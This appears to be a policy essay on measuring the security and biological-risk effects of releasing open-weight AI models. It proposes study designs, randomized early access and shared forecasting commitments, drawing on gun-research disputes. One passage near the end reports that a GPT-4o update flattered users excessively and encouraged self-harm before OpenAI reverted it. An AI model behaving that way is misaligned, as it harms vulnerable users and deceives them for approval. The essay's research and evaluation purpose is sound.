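Some software projects will start using AI to repair their code earlier than others. Researchers could compare the change in break-ins at each project with the change at similar projects that haven't started yet. They would need each project's starting date, the model it used, and the dates when maintainers learned of each flaw, when they published a patch and when users installed it. Good maintenance is the most likely confounder, because well-funded projects with attentive maintainers will probably start first and might have become safer even without AI.

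The closest existing study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), concerns companies. It examined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 13 large American organizations (including itself) for defensive work. Relative to 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, the organizations with access published about 120% more flaws in their own software. A test using a pretend launch date one year earlier found no effect, which supports this result. But relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, partly because that comparison had to stop after two months, when Anthropic expanded the program.

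A company that publishes more flaws doesn't necessarily suffer fewer attacks. Mosk found that the share of published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number exploited didn't change measurably relative to the other large firms. If attackers exploit 7 of a company's 400 published flaws, and later 7 of 800, the share halves but the number of attacks doesn't fall. The data could rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. Attackers also didn't have the model, so the study is evidence about restricted access, not open release.

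The time it takes to fix a flaw can also be misleading. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats the publication, patching and review of a security notice as separate events because no single delay describes the whole process. In one disclosure program that Lbath and colleagues studied, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026, but that figure covers only the flaws that companies fixed. If maintainers fix 90 of 100 reports one year and 250 of 1,000 the next, the median can stay the same while the number left unfixed grows from 10 to 750. This could happen, since maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent them in bulk.

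Even a perfect version of this study would show only how much AI repair helps a project when attackers may have the same model, not whether the project would have been safer if nobody had released the model.

### Attacks that a model can and cannot aid

Parker's most convincing result was that assaults with guns rose while other serious assaults did not. An AI study could make the same kind of comparison between attacks that a released model can help with and attacks that it can't. Testers would have to sort attacks into the two groups before the release, so that nobody could choose the groups to suit the results. Researchers would then need counts of both kinds of attack at the same organizations before and after the release.

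Existing tests could help sort software flaws by whether AI is better at exploiting or repairing them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems could exploit and repair the same 209 flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, though that difference could be due to chance. On 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, Opus 4.7 succeeded at every attack but only 11 repairs. If an open model showed the same pattern, people who expect it to favor attackers should predict that break-ins through this kind of flaw will rise more than break-ins through other kinds.

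The most likely confounder is a closed model that gains the same skills at about the same time. Researchers could partly avoid it by concentrating on attacks that closed models reliably refuse to help with. Attackers who switch methods could also distort the comparison. Suppose there are 100 attacks of a kind that the open model makes easier and 100 of a kind that it doesn't, and 20 attackers switch from the second kind to the first. The first kind rises by 20% and the second falls by 20%, so the comparison shows a 40-point increase although the total hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore report both counts as well as the difference.

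### People without the hardware or the language

Many people can download Kimi K3 but can't run it, because it needs dozens of specialized chips. The larger version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, needs only one, according to Commey. When someone publishes a smaller version of a powerful model, casual criminals and small organizations gain access that well-funded groups already had. Researchers could check whether the attacks typical of casual criminals then rise relative to those of well-funded groups. They would need running costs for each version and attack records that distinguish the two kinds of attacker. The most likely confounder is rented or stolen computing power, which lets some people without their own hardware use the original model from the start.

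Comparing languages may work better for fraud. If a new open model were the first to write convincing Hungarian, fraudulent messages in Hungarian should become more common relative to those in English, which older models already wrote well. This study would need fraud reports and model test scores in many languages. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that people can adapt open models to languages that commercial developers neglect, so open models may improve at different times in different languages. But closed chatbots and translation services may improve in the same language at the same time, which is the most likely confounder.

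### Drawing lots for early access

Giving defenders early access to a model offers the best chance of a real experiment. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to roughly 150 more organizations. A developer planning an open release could instead randomly choose half of 300 eligible organizations to receive the model three months before it publishes the weights. The other half would get the model on release day, at the same time as attackers.

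Comparing the two groups after the public release would show how much a head start helps compared with giving everyone the model at once, but not whether release is safer than no release, since both groups would face attackers who have the model.

The experiment would need records of patches and break-ins at every organization, and break-ins may be too rare to show a difference between the groups. Suppose 5% of the later group suffer a serious break-in in the three months after release, and early access halves that rate. The experiment would need about 900 organizations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 150 in each, it would probably miss it.

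Hired testers could produce more data by trying to break into every organization that agrees to take part. They should keep trying after the first repair. In Heldt and colleagues' tests, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 checks made after a defender had stopped the first one, though the checks weren't independent.

The most likely remaining source of error is that patches spread. If an organization in the early group repairs software that the later group also uses, both groups become safer and the experiment understates the benefit. The developer could reduce this problem by randomly assigning organizations that share software as a group, or by measuring only repairs to systems each organization built for itself.

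### Bounds on the total effect

None of these comparisons measures the total effect of a release. To estimate that effect, researchers may have to rely on bounds, as Manski and Pepper did for Virginia. Suppose reported break-ins rise from 1,000 to 1,150 in the year after a release. If past changes suggest that the number would have been between 950 and 1,200 without the release, then the release caused anything from 50 fewer break-ins to 200 more.

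This calculation needs several years of consistent counts and an independent estimate of how many victims report. Changes in reporting are the most likely source of error. If victims reported 40% of break-ins before the release and between 40% and 50% afterwards, the true number went from 2,500 to between 2,300 and 2,875. Under the same assumption about past changes, the number without the release would have been between 2,375 and 3,000. The release could therefore have caused anything from 700 fewer break-ins to 500 more. These bounds are too wide to settle the dispute, but they show that measuring how many victims report would be worth funding.

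### What to measure before a release

Researchers can't reconstruct most of these data afterwards, so they should start collecting them before a release:

- Use of models. Downloads are a poor guide, because one company may download a model hundreds of times while another runs a single copy for thousands of employees. Surveys of randomly chosen organizations could ask what they use and check some of the answers. Commey suggests recording when a developer announces a model, offers it as a service and publishes its weights, and when different groups can actually run it.
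- Time to patch. This should include the time until users install the patch, and it should count flaws that nobody has fixed.
- Attempted and successful attacks. If attempts double from 10,000 to 20,000 while successes fall from 100 to 80, attackers have become more active and defenders better at stopping them. A count of successes alone would show only the improvement.
- Near misses, such as an intruder who reaches a power plant's controls but does no damage, or a supplier that refuses a suspicious order for DNA.

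Commey warns that without such records nobody can distinguish a real head start for defenders from privileged access that never protected anyone.

### What quiet years show about biological attacks

Near misses matter most when disasters are too rare to count. Suppose disasters happen independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of none in n years is

exp(−r × n).

If disasters happen at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n a year. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave surgeons the same rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for use when a complication hasn't occurred in any of more than 30 patients.

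| Years without a disaster | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

The rule is a useful check on Zuckerberg's point in Meta's essay that biological and chemical misuse "has rarely become a significant issue". If 30 years passed without a biological attack that killed 100,000 people, the upper limit would be 0.1 such attacks a year, so the record would be consistent with one every ten years on average.

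Experts think the risk is much lower than that, but still worth worrying about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The survey wasn't limited to deliberate attacks, so the comparison is rough.

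Thirty quiet years do little to show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. A quiet period that long would happen about 91% of the time at the lower rate and about 64% of the time at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end up giving the lower one a probability of only 59%. Ruling out the higher rate in this way would take 200 quiet years.

Most of those 30 years also came before AI could help much. Kimi K3's weights have been public for only a little over four months, and a period that short without a disaster rules out only rates above about eight a year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but that belief rests on other knowledge. An attacker who started work on the day of the release might also still be preparing.

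The upper limit, 3/n, is also a poor estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using it out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and that analysts should state what they already believe and update it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. If the rates of two kinds of accident were both at their upper limits, the chance of seeing neither would be only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). A record with no accidents therefore doesn't justify opponents of release in treating 3/n as the likely danger, or supporters in treating the risk as zero.

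Zuckerberg's explanation for the rarity of such attacks, that they pay less than hacking, matters more than the rarity itself. If few people want to carry one out, better AI may not change much. But if some people want to and lack the skill, the past record is a poor predictor of what will happen when AI supplies it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, so at least one group had the motive without the ability. We would learn more from a careful count of such failures than from another year with few or no attacks.

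### How both sides could agree to settle the dispute

Better data won't end the argument if each side can explain away any result. The gun dispute suggests some rules that both sides could accept before the next large study.

Researchers should write down what they expect before running these studies. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists expected 40%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting expected 16%, about three times the actual rate.

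Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the trial may not fully explain the change. By their own forecasts, their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

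The signatories of the open-weights letter and Amodei could make similar commitments. For example, when a new open model is released, each side could predict how the number of break-ins using the flaws it exploits best will change over the following year, compared with other break-ins. Each should also say which result would change its policy, since it's easy to make a prediction when nothing depends on it. Predictions could expose overconfidence in either direction. Most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

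Both sides also need access to the same data. Lott shared his, which let critics find errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. AI companies can't publish their logs without exposing their customers, but they could let researchers from both sides study the logs in a secure facility.

The opponents should then analyze the data together. They could agree on the comparison, the control variables and the code before seeing any results, and publish a single paper that states where they still disagree. Gun researchers instead spent years finding mistakes in one another's published work. Disagreements about assumptions would remain, but a joint paper would separate them from data errors such as miscoded counties and wrong dates.

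A panel could grade the resulting evidence, as RAND did for gun laws. Lbath and colleagues have graded 15 ways to protect software. They rate the evidence as strong for programming languages that prevent memory errors but weak for controls on who may use an AI model, because nobody has measured how such controls affect misuse. The new panel's grades should distinguish evidence that an effect is small from a lack of evidence, since many people confused the two after the 2004 panel. The new panel should publish updates on fixed dates, and more often than RAND did, because open models now trail closed ones by only months.

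The best-known AI expert report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, works differently. It has more than 30 writers, and its reviewers include Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The writers have full control over the text, including which comments to accept. They summarize existing research and make no specific policy recommendations.

This process is good at describing what a broad group of experts can accept, and regular editions keep the report fairly current. It also draws on outside forecasts. But nothing in its published description requires opponents to commit to predictions or to analyze data together. The 2004 gun panel reran the disputed regressions and learned how fragile they were, which a summary of the published papers might have missed. An AI panel with the same task could work alongside the existing report.

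### Decisions that can't wait for the evidence

Policymakers will have to make some decisions before any of these studies is finished. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma is harder because a developer can reverse its decision only if it has kept the model closed. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

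Suppose a new model will be useful for four years. Releasing it has an 80% chance of producing a net gain of 25 units a year and a 20% chance of producing a net loss of 75 units a year. One year of use or study would reveal which is true.

| Decision | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 |
| Study the model for a year, then publish the weights if it is safe | 60 |
| Offer it now as a service and withdraw it after a year if it is harmful | 65 |

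Publishing the weights now is better than never releasing the model, but worse than waiting, because the developer can't stop the harm after the first year. The service does best because it provides the benefits immediately and can still be withdrawn. This assumes the service is as useful as open weights, which it won't be for everyone.

Waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something. If the developer learned nothing from the study, publishing a year late would give an expected gain of 15 instead of 20. Waiting can also fail because of competitors. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable open model in three months, only those three months depend on the decision. Publishing now would bring an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 3.75, so it would be slightly better than waiting. In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to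 be global, including in China, to be effective.

Delaying release has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Hospitals that have to keep patient records on their own computers and people without reliable internet access may have no good substitute for open weights. Safety researchers also need the weights for some of their work. If a company suffers a break-in that an unreleased model would have prevented, no threat report will list the delay as the cause. Anyone who asks for evidence that release does harm should also ask for evidence that delay does, and study both with equally careful comparisons.

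Zuckerberg argues that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership in AI, but he does not estimate that risk. He also says that more time may lead to safer solutions when American companies are further ahead. The risk from a month's delay therefore depends on how close competitors are.

For biology, decision-makers have little evidence besides tests and forecasts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be 1.25%, and that closed weights, stronger safeguards and screening of DNA orders would together reduce it to about 0.4%. That reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 85,000 if each killed 10 million. Faster medical research might well save more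 than 850 lives a year, but it would have to be remarkably successful to save 85,000. The survey summary doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from closed weights, and governments could require DNA screening even if every model were open.

A decision to wait should therefore come with a study, an end date and conditions for changing course. Commey suggests reviewing the decision if a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, running costs fall sharply, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deliver promised repairs. Developers can also release a model in stages, first as a service, then to selected defenders, and finally as open weights. OpenAI took 264 days from announcing GPT-2 to publishing its largest version, while Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3, a gap too short for almost any of the studies described here.
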